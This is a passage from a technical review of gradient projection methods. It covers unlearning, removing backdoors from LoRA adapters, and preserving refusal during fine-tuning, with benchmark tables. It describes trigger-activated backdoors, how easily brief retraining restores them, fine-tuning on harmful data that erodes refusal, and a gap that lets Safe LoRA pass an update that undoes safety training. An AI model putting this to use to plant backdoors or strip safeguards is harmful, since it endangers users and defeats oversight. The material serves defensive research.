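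Gradient Projection Memory uses far less memory but blocks directions much faster. Blocking one input direction prevents changes along it in every row of the matrix, so each entry blocks 4,096 weight directions in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. Saha and colleagues found that 78% of the gradient space was blocked after five unrelated datasets. Once all of it is blocked, the network can learn nothing more. Related tasks block the space more slowly because they share input directions. In the same type of network, 20 miniImageNet tasks blocked 76% of it.

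A higher threshold protects old tasks better but fills the memory sooner, leaving less room to learn new ones. In their Permuted MNIST network, Saha and colleagues lowered the threshold to 95% in the first layer, which contained 87% of the weights, so that the network could still learn later tasks.

Recent work also tries to reduce the computation required. *Stabilizing the Modality Gap* (2025) criticises earlier methods for storing large matrices of layer inputs, repeating computationally intensive decompositions and protecting the same number of directions in every layer, although layers differ greatly in how many they use. Its method chooses the number separately for each layer. *Beyond Retention* (2026) applies the projection only to LoRA's two small matrices, which makes it practical for models with billions of weights. But it projects gradients rather than optimiser steps, so with AdamW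 its updates can still move weights in the blocked directions.

### Unlearning by protecting what should stay

Someone who withdraws their data from a training set may want a model that behaves as if it had never seen that data. Retraining from scratch achieves this but is slow. Most faster methods train the model to do badly on the data it should forget, which also tends to worsen its performance on other data. Projection can limit that damage by blocking weight updates along the directions that matter for performance on the remaining data.

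Hoang, Rana and colleagues (2023), in *Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks*, adapted Gradient Projection Memory to unlearning as Projected-Gradient Unlearning. Their loss lowers the probability of the correct label on the images to be forgotten and spreads the remaining probability more evenly across the other labels. The method then removes the part of each gradient that lies along the main input directions of the retained data. It does not need to store that data, because the original training run saves a summary, RRᵀ, for each layer, and subtracting the forgotten images' contribution gives the summary for the retained data.

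One experiment removed the influence of 500 aeroplane images from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and compared the result with a network retrained without those images. Test error was 9.86% after unlearning and 9.78% after retraining. Error on the forgotten images was 9.92% after unlearning and 9.28% after retraining, and error on the retained images was almost zero in both networks. Unlearning took 88 seconds and retraining took 1,021.

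They also trained an attacker to detect whether a model had seen the forgotten images. Its score fell from 0.640 to 0.534, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Forgetting got slightly harder with repetition. After four rounds of deleting 1,000 images each, error on the latest batch was 11.3%, compared with 9.7% for a retrained network, though test error stayed close to the retrained network's.

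Blocking was a hindrance when the goal was to correct the model. In another experiment, Hoang and colleagues swapped the labels of similar classes, such as cats and dogs, and then tried to correct the resulting errors. To relabel a cat correctly, the model must use what it learned about cats from the retained data, so the useful change lies partly along protected directions. They therefore had to loosen the constraint in the last layer. With 25,000 wrong labels, accuracy then rose from 45.4% to 83.1%, compared with 86.9% for a network trained only on the clean examples.

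*Go Beyond Your Means* (Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues, 2025) addresses unlearning when only a small sample of retained data is available. Its method, OrthoGrad, draws a few retained examples at each step and computes a separate loss gradient for each. It then removes from the forgetting gradient any component that lies in the span of those gradients. The protected gradients are never out of date because they are computed at the current weights, but each step protects only the examples in its batch. Earlier methods averaged the retained gradients first, which protects a single direction and allows a step to harm one example as long as it helps another.

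They tested this by making Whisper-Tiny, a small speech-recognition model, fail on one speaker while still transcribing everyone else. The table shows the percentage of words the model got wrong, averaged over five choices of speaker.

| Version | Other speakers (test set) | New recordings of the forgotten speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 11.1 | 10.1 |
| Block the average retained gradient | 29.4 | 64.3 |
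| Block each retained gradient | 26.9 | 96.4 |
| Block each, and train only LoRA matrices | 16.4 | 81.2 |
| The same, plus training on retained speech | 14.0 | 98.5 |

The full version did much better on other speakers than the nearest rival method, which reached 32.5%. Projection explains only part of the gain. With separate blocking alone, the error for other speakers was still more than double its original level, and restricting the update to LoRA brought the largest improvement. Separate blocking did make results more consistent across speakers, whereas they varied widely with averaged gradients.

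This goal also differs from imitating a retrained model, which would never have heard the speaker and would probably transcribe them about as well as any other unfamiliar speaker. For image deletion, Shamsian and colleagues set a target closer to that standard. They aimed to lower a model's accuracy on 5,000 forgotten ImageNet photographs to its accuracy on unseen photographs. A vision transformer's accuracy on the forgotten photographs fell from 94.3% to 81.0%, and its test accuracy fell from 81.1% to 78.2%. The run took 2,657 seconds, more than twice as long as the closest method that averages retained gradients, because separate gradients take longer to compute.

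Projection can work even with no retained data. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning with Proxy Adversarial Data Generation*, altered the forgotten images slightly until the model assigned them to other classes, then used them as stand-ins for those classes when building the blocklist. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the forgotten class fell from 64.0% to 1.4%, while accuracy on the other classes rose from 83.8% to 85.5%. They attribute the rise to optimising the forgotten images' replacement labels to help the remaining classes.

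In all these methods, the projection protects only the retained data. The forgetting comes from the loss, so the projection does not guarantee it, and researchers have to measure how much the model forgot.

### Removing the unwanted direction itself

One can instead find the direction that produces an unwanted behaviour and project it out of the weights, without further training. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, tested how much of the behaviour this removes, using LoRA adapters with backdoors. An adapter is a LoRA update that people can share separately from the model. A model using an adapter with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger phrase appears, then produces something harmful, such as a malicious command.

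For each weight matrix that the adapter modified, they compared the adapter's output with and without extra phrases added to the request. They took the strongest direction in the difference, u, and replaced the LoRA matrix B with (I − uuᵀ)B. In a model with half a billion weights, this cut the attack success rate across 20 variants of the trigger from 60.4% to 0.0%. Sharing a single direction among matrices of the same output size, instead of using a separate one for each, left the rate at 24.2%, and random directions did not reduce it at all.

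Brief retraining on five samples restored the backdoor, raising attack success to between 91.7% and 100% for the standard projections that Fu and Gao tested, including versions that project both sides of the update. The clean base model is the right comparison, because retraining can also install a backdoor where none existed. Attack success on the clean model was still 0% after one pass over the same samples but reached 100% after two. So the projected adapters were vulnerable mainly because they relearned the backdoor faster.

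That head start distinguishes suppression from erasure. A suppressed behaviour no longer appears in tests, but enough of the weight change behind it remains to make relearning easy. After erasure, a model should relearn the behaviour no faster than one that never had it. Removing one direction from each matrix left the adapter's response to the trigger at 58% of its original length.

Fu and Gao matched the clean model's resistance by removing six directions from both sides of each update. Attack success then stayed at 0% after the first pass and reached 100% after the second. But this removed about two thirds of B's length, along with much of whatever else the adapter had learned. In a control, they scrambled the poisoned adapter's directions but kept its length, and attack success also stayed at 0% after the first pass, which confirmed that direction mattered more than size. Subtraction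 alone cannot make a model more resistant than the clean one, so to do that they had to add directions from a harmless adapter.

The removed direction may also not have been bad in itself. The method worked even when the added phrases were polite endings such as "thank you", because B amplifies its own strongest direction whatever the phrase is. The same procedure also removed much of the skill from a harmless adapter that had taught the model to answer briefly. Its average replies grew from 56 characters to 119, close to the base model's 141. In both cases, the projection removed the adapter's main direction, which was harmful only in the poisoned adapter. In one model, Spark-X2.6-4B, the backdoor was spread across all eight of the adapter's directions, and removing one lowered attack success only from 17.5% to 16.2%.

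Projecting a direction out of finished weights also does not restrict later training. At the first step of retraining, an average of 3.5% of the gradient's squared length lay along the direction that Fu and Gao had just removed, about 31 times the share along a random direction. A blocklist enforced during retraining would have blocked that 3.5% but not the other 96.5%.

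## Blocking updates that conflict with safety

A blocklist can protect refusal the same way it protects old tasks in continual learning, by blocking updates in directions that would weaken refusal. Researchers have looked for these directions in the gradient on a few safety examples and in the input vectors that harmful prompts produce at each layer.

### Checking each step against a safety gradient

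Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, consider a company that fine-tunes its model on a customer's data and then hosts the result. The company has a small trusted set of harmful prompts with safe answers. At each training step, SafeGrad does the following:

1. Compute the task gradient g on a batch of the customer's data.
2. Compute the safety gradient s on a batch from the trusted set.
3. Take the inner product g·s. If it is negative, a step that lowers the task loss would raise the safety loss, so replace g with g − (g·s/‖s‖²)s, which is at right angles to s.
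4. If the inner product is zero or positive, leave g alone.
5. Add ρs, where ρ is normally 1, and step in the opposite direction to the total.

This is a blocklist with a single entry that changes at every step and applies only when the two gradients conflict.

Suppose a model has two weights, with task gradient g = (2, −6) and safety gradient s = (1, 1). The inner product is −4 and the squared length of s is 2, so SafeGrad subtracts −2 times s from g, which leaves (4, −4). Adding s gives (5, −3). With a small learning rate η, this step lowers the task loss by about 28η and the safety loss by about 2η. Adding the gradients without the correction would give (3, −5), which lowers the task loss by about 36η but raises the safety loss by about 2η. If g were (2, 6), the inner product would be 8 and SafeGrad would keep all of g. An unconditional blocklist would reduce g to (−2, 2), removing movement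 that lowers both losses.

The choice of safety loss matters because training on the text of a refusal rewards only those particular words. SafeGrad instead uses the KL divergence, a measure of the gap between two probability distributions, to compare the model's predictions on the trusted set with those of a frozen copy of the original. The first step is unconstrained, and the block takes effect only once the model has begun to drift, because while the two models are identical the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero.

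Yi and colleagues tested SafeGrad on Gemma-3-4B with 1,000 training examples. Most came from SST-2, where the task is to judge whether film reviews are positive, and 5% to 25% were harmful requests with compliant answers. The table shows the percentage of answers to 1,000 harmful prompts that Llama Guard flagged as unsafe, and the task accuracy averaged over the five mixtures.

| Method | 5% harmful | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | Task accuracy |
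|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 54.1 | 53.8 | 94.3% |
| Lisa: alternate between task and safety data | 13.1 | 26.8 | 36.5 | 43.3 | 44.5 | 94.1% |
| SafeInstr: mix in safety examples | 3.1 | 16.7 | 24.2 | 32.7 | 37.5 | 94.2% |
| BESA: secret safety trigger added to prompts | 5.0 | 11.1 | 17.0 | 20.2 | 22.5 | 93.6% |
| PTST: add a safety prompt only after training | 3.7 | 7.3 | 13.6 | 14.2 | 19.7 | 93.4% |
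| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 93.7% |

Every other defence weakened as the harmful share rose, while SafeGrad stayed near 4%. The result held on two larger models, where SafeGrad averaged 2.9% on Llama-3-8B and 5.8% on Qwen2.5-7B and kept task accuracy within half a point of ordinary fine-tuning. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, SafeGrad raised Gemma's accuracy from 60.0% to 66.2%. However, the test conditions were favourable, because the harmful training examples and the trusted examples both came from an enriched version of BeaverTails, and the test prompts came from BeaverTails too.

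It is less clear that the projection produces SafeGrad's results. The average cosine between the task and safety gradients, which is their inner product after scaling both to length one, was −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. At a cosine of −0.05, the projection removes only 0.25% of the task gradient's squared length. SafeGrad also adds a safety gradient at every step, which alone would pull the model back toward refusing.

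Some of the experiments help to separate these effects. With 20% harmful data, SafeInstr left 32.7% of answers unsafe, SafeGrad with an ordinary refusal-text loss left 11.7%, and SafeGrad with the KL loss left 4.4%. The KL loss also needed much less safety data. With only ten safety examples, it left 4.6% of answers unsafe, against 31.5% for the refusal-text loss. But SafeInstr gives safety examples less weight than SafeGrad does, so the gap between 32.7% and 11.7% combines the effect of projection with that of extra safety training. None of these comparisons includes a run that keeps the added gradient but drops the projection, which would separate the two effects.

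On clean data, the cosine between the fine-tuning and safety gradients averaged 0.02, so they did not conflict on average and SafeGrad had little to block. A model fine-tuned on clean data would therefore get most of its protection from the safety gradient that SafeGrad adds. Yi and colleagues also trained with AdamW, so the weight updates can still contain part of the blocked component.

*NeuronGuard* (2026) uses a variant that interferes less with learning the task. When the gradients conflict, it corrects one of them at random and leaves the other unchanged. In the two-weight example, correcting the safety gradient turns (1, 1) into (1.2, 0.4). Adding the unchanged task gradient gives (3.2, −5.6), and a step based on this sum raises the safety loss by 2.4η. So about half of the conflicting steps may still damage safety. This is less risky for *NeuronGuard* than for SafeGrad because an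 earlier stage of its training has already made the model's refusals more robust.

### A protected subspace from one example

A single safety gradient computed from a small batch is noisy, and refusal may depend on several directions. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) introduce safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), which instead protects a low-rank safety subspace by removing the components of the task gradient that conflict with it. They found that safety gradients lie in a small subspace while task gradients spread over a much larger one, and that one example is enough to estimate the dominant safety direction.

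A single example can provide several directions because each of its tokens adds a rank-one term to a weight matrix's gradient. An example with 60 tokens gives a gradient of rank 60 at most, whatever the example is about, so one example's gradient has low rank partly because the example has few tokens. The method is plausible because different safety examples share their directions.

*Safety at One Shot* (2026), which repairs fine-tuned models by training them on a single refusal, supports this. In every model tested, the gradient subspace from one general refusal example overlapped with that of a whole batch by more than 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The single examples differed only slightly in phrasing and emphasis, though, so an example about one narrow kind of harm might overlap less with the batch.

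Zhang, Hu and colleagues prove that SPF converges on the task and that safety drift is bounded. In their experiments, it kept task performance and recovered nearly all of the original model's safety, including after fine-tuning on adversarial data and over long runs. They also report that the safety and task subspaces are often negatively correlated, and that harmless data can badly damage safety. This result and the cosine of 0.02 that Yi and colleagues measured on clean data can both be true, because a cosine over the whole gradient is an average and can hide conflict along a few important directions. If so, a rule that checks only the overall inner product will miss some of the damage that SPF is designed to catch.

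### Keeping harmful prompts' outputs fixed

Blocking these updates doesn't require a safety gradient. Gradient Projection Memory protected old tasks by blocking weight updates along the input directions that their data used. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced GuardSpace, which does the same for the input directions that harmful prompts use.

Take a layer with weight matrix W. Run the original model on a sample of harmful prompts and store the layer's input vectors as the columns of a matrix X. An update ΔW leaves the layer's outputs on those prompts unchanged if ΔWX = 0. GuardSpace guarantees this in three steps:

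1. Compute C = XXᵀ, a square matrix whose size depends on the layer and not on the number of prompts.
2. Find the directions q for which Cq = 0. For any such q, qᵀXXᵀq = ‖Xᵀq‖² = 0, so q is at right angles to every stored input. These directions make up the null space.
3. Put an orthonormal basis of the null space into the columns of Q, form the projector P = QQᵀ, and replace ΔW with ΔWP throughout training.

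Since QᵀX = 0, PX is also 0, so (W + ΔWP)X = WX + ΔW(PX) = WX. This holds for any ΔW, regardless of how long training runs or what the data contains.

The input vector x of a prompt outside the sample is the sum of a part inside the span of the stored inputs and a remainder r. The first part adds nothing to the change in output, which is ΔWr. Suppose inputs have three entries and the sampled prompts gave (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so that P keeps only the third entry. An unsampled prompt with input (1, 1, 0) is fully protected, but the output for (1, 0, 1) changes by the whole third column of ΔW, and the algebra doesn't limit how large or harmful that change is. Zhang, Yang and colleagues expect the protection to extend to unseen requests if the sample covers enough patterns of malicious intent. That depends on the data, so only experiments can test it.

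Two further gaps affect even the sampled prompts. First, if X contains only the prompts' tokens, the guarantee covers only the first token of the answer, because the vectors for later tokens may lie outside the span. Second, an exact null space may not exist. Most matrices in Llama-2-7B take inputs with 4,096 entries, while 520 prompts of ten tokens each would supply 5,200 vectors, normally enough to span the whole space and leave no permitted direction. An implementation that stores every token must then treat very small eigenvalues of C as zero, which makes the protection approximate.

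GuardSpace also changes how LoRA's trainable matrices are initialised. It decomposes the product WC, which emphasises the parts of W that respond most strongly to harmful prompts. It then freezes the large components and uses the 128 smallest to initialise the matrices.

Its main tests used Llama-2-7B-Chat, with a projector built from 520 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers to unseen malicious prompts after training on GSM8K mixed with a growing share of harmful examples. AsFT is Yang and colleagues' penalty on movement away from the alignment direction, and Safe LoRA is Hsu and colleagues' projection method.

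| Method | 0% harmful | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 8.8 | 40.8 | 56.0 | 34.0 | 60.0 | 24.5% |
| Safe LoRA | 8.8 | 22.8 | 36.0 | 33.2 | 40.8 | 23.8% |
| SafeInstr | 5.2 | 13.2 | 17.6 | 37.2 | 43.6 | 21.0% |
| AsFT | 2.4 | 7.2 | 14.4 | 15.8 | 20.8 | 24.3% |
| GuardSpace | 2.8 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 25.9% |

Plain LoRA's drop to 34.0% at a 15% harmful share suggests that single runs vary a lot, so gaps of a point or two mean little, but GuardSpace's lead is much larger. At a 10% harmful share, GuardSpace also cut unsafe answers from 48.0% to 1.2% on SST-2 and from 17.6% to 2.4% on AGNEWS, a news-classification task, with slightly higher accuracy than LoRA on both. On GSM8K, unsafe answers fell from 30.0% to 3.2% in Qwen-2-7B, which lost one point of accuracy, and from 50.0% to 2.8% in Gemma-2-9B.

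Here the projector accounts for most of the reduction in unsafe answers. Without it, 52.0% of the Llama model's answers were unsafe, almost as many as with plain LoRA. With the projector and an ordinary LoRA start, 5.2% were unsafe, and replacing that start with the method's own lowered the rate to 3.6%.

The projector's effectiveness depends on how many prompts it is built from. One built from 120 prompts left 24.8% of answers unsafe, while one built from 220 or more left at most 4% to 6% unsafe. Swapping the source of the prompts among three public collections made only a small difference. This is decent evidence that a projector built from a few hundred ordinary harmful prompts also works on other ordinary harmful prompts. Whether it works on requests that are disguised, or written in another style or language, remains an open question.

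### Adding a constraint on internal vectors

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, think a projector is not enough. To first order, the change in a layer's output is the sum of two terms, the weight change ΔW applied to the old input and the old weights applied to Δh, the change in the input. Constraining one layer's weights controls only the first term. They conclude that a model can reach a harmful answer through shifted internal vectors even when its weights barely change.

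The argument is weaker than it looks because, on a fixed prompt, a layer's input can change only if training has changed an earlier layer. If a projector protects every trained matrix exactly, the vectors for the sampled prompts do not shift. The second term matters when some matrices are unprotected, when the null space is approximate and small errors build up from layer to layer, or when the prompt was not in the sample. All three conditions are realistic, so an extra safeguard is still reasonable.

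Their method, coupled weight and activation constraints (CWAC), first builds a projector much like GuardSpace's for the last matrix of a layer's MLP module, keeping the directions whose eigenvalues fall below a small threshold. It then adds a penalty to the training loss, computed from features linked to refusal. These features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. At each step, CWAC runs a batch of harmful prompts through the model and penalises the squared distance between the refusal features and their values in the original model.

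The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers and the task accuracy, averaged over fine-tuning on SST-2, AGNEWS and GSM8K.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning: unsafe / accuracy | AsFT | CWAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52.5 / 85.0 | 18.9 / 78.1 | 10.8 / 85.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.0 / 87.2 | 17.6 / 73.8 | 9.8 / 87.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.5 / 85.8 | 33.7 / 74.3 | 24.2 / 85.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42.2 / 90.7 | 29.5 / 86.4 | 10.1 / 91.6 |

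CWAC became less effective as Peng and colleagues mixed more harmful examples into SST-2. On Llama-2-7B, unsafe answers rose from 10.5% with 5% harmful examples to 30.8% with 50%, while AsFT's rose from 38.5% to 45.8%. The learning rate had an even larger effect. As it increased to 0.0001, CWAC's unsafe answers rose from 35% to 68%, compared with 80% for ordinary fine-tuning. If the null space were exact and the sample covered the test prompts, the learning rate would make no difference. In practice, the constraint slows the loss of refusal but does not prevent a large enough update from causing it.

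The projector and the penalty each beat most rival defences when used alone, and using both did best on all four models. This supports combining them, whether or not the theory is sound.

These figures are hard to compare with GuardSpace's. After ordinary training on GSM8K with no harmful data, the Llama-2 chat model gave unsafe answers 8.8% of the time and solved 24.6% of problems in the experiments of Zhang, Yang and colleagues. In those of Peng and colleagues, it gave unsafe answers 52.2% of the time and solved 70.8% of problems. Different prompts and training settings could account for the safety gap. The gap in maths accuracy is harder to explain, so CWAC's scores are hard to interpret except against its own baselines.

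### Rotating the weights before freezing them

The simplest blocklist freezes individual weights. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, argue that this protects the wrong units, because safety behaviour depends on combinations of weights. Their method, WSR-Tune, changes the coordinates first:

1. Run harmful prompts with their refusals through the model and collect each layer's inputs.
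2. Use singular value decomposition to find the main directions of those inputs, and put them into the columns of a square matrix U.
3. Rewrite the layer's weights as W̃ = WU, so that each coefficient in W̃ describes how one output responds to one input direction.
4. Score each coefficient by the size of the safety loss's gradient with respect to it, and freeze the top 10%.
5. Train the other 90% on the task.

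WSR-Tune is a blocklist, since everything it does not list may change. Unlike the null-space methods, it can block an input direction for one output and leave it free for another. For example, in a row with two weights and the input directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, freezing the coefficient of the first direction keeps the sum of the weights constant but still lets both weights change. The optimiser updates the coefficients directly, so Adam's rescaling cannot change a frozen one.

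Kim and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on harmless maths data, then tested them with direct harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around refusal). The table shows task accuracy and the average attack success rate, measured by checking responses for refusal keywords. The task was GSM8K for every model except Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained on competition problems.

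| Method | Llama-2-7B: attacks / accuracy | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 20.8 / 41.2 | 10.0 / 45.9 | 9.3 / 12.1 | 5.4 / 69.8 |
| SafeInstr | 13.6 / 38.4 | 5.8 / 46.6 | 6.2 / 14.0 | 8.5 / 70.9 |
| Lisa | 10.0 / 14.4 | 1.4 / 36.2 | 3.5 / 11.3 | 3.0 / 65.3 |
| AsFT | 5.3 / 19.7 | 0.9 / 28.4 | 3.4 / 5.7 | 4.8 / 36.6 |
| WSR-Tune | 6.9 / 39.0 | 1.4 / 49.6 | 5.6 / 13.7 | 5.0 / 70.8 |

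In each column, some other method was safer than WSR-Tune but less accurate, often much less. WSR-Tune ranks first on a combined score that weights a point of accuracy the same as a point of attack success. The main baselines do not include SafeGrad, SPF, GuardSpace or CWAC, so WSR-Tune's rank among the blocklist methods is unknown.

The rotation itself accounts for only a small part of the reduction in attack success. On Llama-2-7B, freezing the most important weights in the original coordinates already cut attack success from 20.8% to 9.2%, with an accuracy of 40.4%. Rotating first cut attack success to 6.9% but lowered accuracy to 39.0%. Adding output-side rotations that carry no safety information resulted in attack success of 8.2% and 8.4%, so part of the 2.3-point improvement from rotation could be chance.

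Using full fine-tuning as the reference also makes WSR-Tune look better on Llama-3.1-8B than a comparison with plain LoRA would. Plain LoRA, with no safety constraint, reached 25.3% accuracy and 5.8% attack success, making it almost as safe as WSR-Tune and nearly twice as accurate. A LoRA version of WSR-Tune lowered attack success to 4.2% with 24.0% accuracy, while Safe LoRA reached 3.9% attack success and 22.0% accuracy. SaLoRA, which like GuardSpace uses a null space derived from layer inputs, did worse than plain LoRA on both measures, with 6.6% attack success and 23.2% accuracy. A null-space projector evidently does not guarantee a good result, and the details of its construction seem to matter.

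### What the defender must have

| Method | Safety data | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGrad | 10 to 100 harmful prompts with safe answers | A frozen copy of the original model and a second gradient at every step |
| SPF | One safety example | Access to the task gradients |
| GuardSpace | At least 220 harmful prompts, without answers | Each layer's inputs, collected before training |
| CWAC | Harmful prompts for the projector, and others for the penalty | A sparse autoencoder trained on about 100 million tokens |
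| WSR-Tune | Harmful prompts paired with refusals | Layer inputs and safety gradients, collected before training |

SafeGrad used almost four times as much GPU memory and time as ordinary fine-tuning, or about twice as much with the less demanding refusal-text loss, and this overhead recurs for every customer. WSR-Tune's preparation took under ten minutes for Llama-2-7B, compared with 39 minutes for training, and a provider can reuse the result for later customers of the same model.

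All five methods also require control of the training run. Peng and colleagues describe CWAC as limited to open models because it needs access to weights and internal vectors. A company that fine-tunes its own closed model for customers also has that access, and it can enforce the constraint because the customers supply only data.

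## Allowing only updates that resemble safety training

The blocklists described so far need example prompts to identify the directions to protect. An allowlist can work without example prompts by taking its directions from the alignment matrix, which is the weight change made by safety training.

Safe LoRA is the best-known method of this kind. AsFT and CSULoRA start from the same matrix, but they discourage or shrink the parts of an update that fall outside the allowlist instead of deleting them.

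### How Safe LoRA works

Hsu and colleagues apply Safe LoRA once, after an ordinary LoRA run has finished:

1. For each weight matrix that LoRA adapted, subtract the base model's weights from the chat model's weights. The result, V, is the alignment matrix.
2. Build a square matrix C from V, intended to project onto the directions in V.
3. Multiply the LoRA update ΔW by C to get its projected version, CΔW.
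4. Compute the cosine between ΔW and CΔW, treating each as one long vector.
5. If the cosine is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise leave ΔW alone.

Because C multiplies the update from the left, it constrains the output side. It is also easy to apply to LoRA because C(BA) = (CB)A, so the engineer only has to replace B with CB, and the adapter keeps its rank and size.

Step 5 applies the allowlist to only some of the matrices. In the main summarisation test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a threshold of 0.35 replaced 7 of the 64 adapted matrices. The other 57 kept their full updates, including the parts outside the allowed directions. Hsu and colleagues accepted this because projecting more matrices reduced task performance further.

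A user without the base weights can still build V by subtracting the weights of a chat model whose refusals have been broken with a few harmful examples. Hsu and colleagues tried this, and the defence worked almost as well as it did with the base weights.

### What the projector computes

C has two versions, and both have problems. The exact version is V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, the textbook formula for projecting onto the column space of V. If V is square and has full rank, its columns span every output direction, and the formula reduces to VV⁻¹(Vᵀ)⁻¹Vᵀ, which is the identity matrix. The allowlist then includes every direction, so the cosine is always 1 and Safe LoRA never changes anything.

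The matrices that Hsu and colleagues adapted in Llama-2-7B are square, with 4,096 rows and columns. A matrix has full rank if none of its singular values is exactly zero, as one would expect after training that updated all the weights. The formula could remove something from a tall matrix, since 4,096 columns cannot span 11,008 output directions. For a wide matrix, the formula's inverse doesn't exist.

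Yet the exact version did change the model, which scored 1.18 for harmfulness on the 1-to-5 scale after training on 100 harmful examples. The identity would have left the score at 4.66. So either V lacked full rank or the computed inverse was inaccurate. Inaccuracy is plausible because forming VᵀV squares the ratio between V's largest and smallest singular values. A ratio of 10,000 becomes 100 million, which is more than 32-bit arithmetic can resolve. If that is what happened, rounding error determined which directions were kept.

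The fast version is C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. Hsu and colleagues introduced it to avoid computing the inverse, which cut the time to build C from 2.17 seconds to 0.0086 seconds. They used it for their main results and in their released code. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) uses the same formula.

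The fast C multiplies the component of an update along V's i-th output direction by σᵢ²/‖V‖, where σᵢ is that direction's singular value. It is not a projection, which would multiply each component by 1 or 0. For example, if V has two singular values, 0.3 and 0.1, its norm is 0.316, and C multiplies the two components by 0.285 and 0.032. If safety training had moved the weights ten times as far in the same pattern, the multipliers would be 2.85 and 0.32, so C would enlarge the first component. Dividing by ‖V‖² instead would remove this dependence on scale, but C would still not be a projection.

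In practice the multipliers are probably tiny. For a square matrix, their average equals the root-mean-square size of V's entries, so if safety training changed a typical weight by 0.001, the average multiplier is 0.001. Replacing ΔW with CΔW would then nearly delete the update, although the few strongest directions may keep far more of it.

The threshold test does not depend on V's scale, because a cosine ignores length. But it doesn't measure resemblance to safety training either. With the singular values 0.3 and 0.1, different updates score as follows:

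| Update | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Equal parts along the strong and the weak direction | 0.78 |
| Entirely along the weak direction | 1.00 |
| One part strong, three parts weak | 0.60 |
| V itself, repeating safety training | 0.96 |
| −V, exactly undoing safety training | 0.96 |

An update along the weak direction gets a perfect score because C shortens it without changing its direction. Updates that mix strong and weak directions in particular proportions score low. Most awkwardly, the score ignores sign, so an update that returned this matrix to its value before safety training would pass any threshold up to 0.96. Harmful fine-tuning doesn't typically produce such an update, since Yang and colleagues found that updates from harmful data lie almost at right angles to V.

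### The 2024 results

Hsu and colleagues tested Safe LoRA on purely harmful data, on dialogue summaries with 100 harmful examples added, and on the harmless Alpaca dataset. Each cell in the table shows harmfulness, then utility. Utility is a word-overlap percentage for summaries and a chat rating out of 10 for the other datasets.

| Model and training data | Original model | LoRA | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
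| Llama-2-7B, 100 harmful examples | 1.058 / 6.31 | 4.66 / 4.54 | 1.055 / 6.34 |
| Llama-3-8B, 100 harmful examples | 1.097 / 5.18 | 4.637 / 5.85 | 1.10 / 5.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, summaries plus harmful | 1.058 / 34% | 2.63 / 50.66% | 1.297 / 49.79% |
| Llama-3-8B, summaries plus harmful | 1.097 / 28.66% | 1.65 / 49.37% | 1.268 / 49.04% |
| Gemma, summaries plus harmful | 1.033 / 32.38% | 3.803 / 49.95% | 2.209 / 46.49% |
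| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 1.058 / 6.31 | 2.25 / 5.06 | 1.09 / 5.62 |

The top row shows the most striking result, but it is the least informative. Hsu and colleagues projected every adapted matrix in that run, and the model ended up almost unchanged, with an attack success rate of 3.03%, the same as the original's to two decimal places. The data contained nothing worth learning, so discarding the whole update would have scored just as well. The same is true of Llama-3, where Safe LoRA returned harmfulness to the original model's level but also lost LoRA's gain in utility.

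The summarisation runs are better evidence because fine-tuning there also taught the model something useful. On Llama-2, Safe LoRA removed most of the harm and lowered the task score by less than one point. Its harmfulness score was close to the 1.27 that LoRA got when trained on the same summaries without harmful examples. SafeInstr, which mixes safety examples into the training data, did nearly as well, with a harmfulness score of 1.32 and a task score of 50.21%.

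Safe LoRA's results were weaker on Llama-3. The attack did less damage, raising harmfulness only to 1.65, and Safe LoRA had to project about 35% of the matrices, compared with 11% for Llama-2. SafeInstr was slightly safer than Safe LoRA, with a harmfulness score of 1.236. When the summaries contained no harmful examples, Safe LoRA lowered Llama-3's task score from 49.04% to 47.64% and harmfulness only from 1.16 to 1.15, so a customer with harmless data would have lost some task performance for almost no gain in safety. On Gemma, Safe LoRA cut attack success from 93% to 32%, but the model still answered about a third of harmful requests.

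The method still worked on Llama-2 when more of the fine-tuning data was harmful. With half the data harmful, it reduced the harmfulness score from 3.915 to 1.312 without lowering the task score. However, the number of projected matrices rose from 7 to 34, so the result depends on projecting more matrices when more of the data is harmful.

None of these experiments includes a norm-matched control, so shrinking the same few matrices might have done as well.

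### Safe LoRA on newer models

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, tested Safe LoRA on four models after LoRA fine-tuning on harmless data, either school maths problems or medical research questions. The table shows the percentage of answers that Llama Guard flagged as unsafe when the models were given one set of harmful requests. SafeMERGE is their own method.

| Model | Training data | Original | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
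|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Maths | 5.0 | 27.8 | 10.2 | 7.5 |
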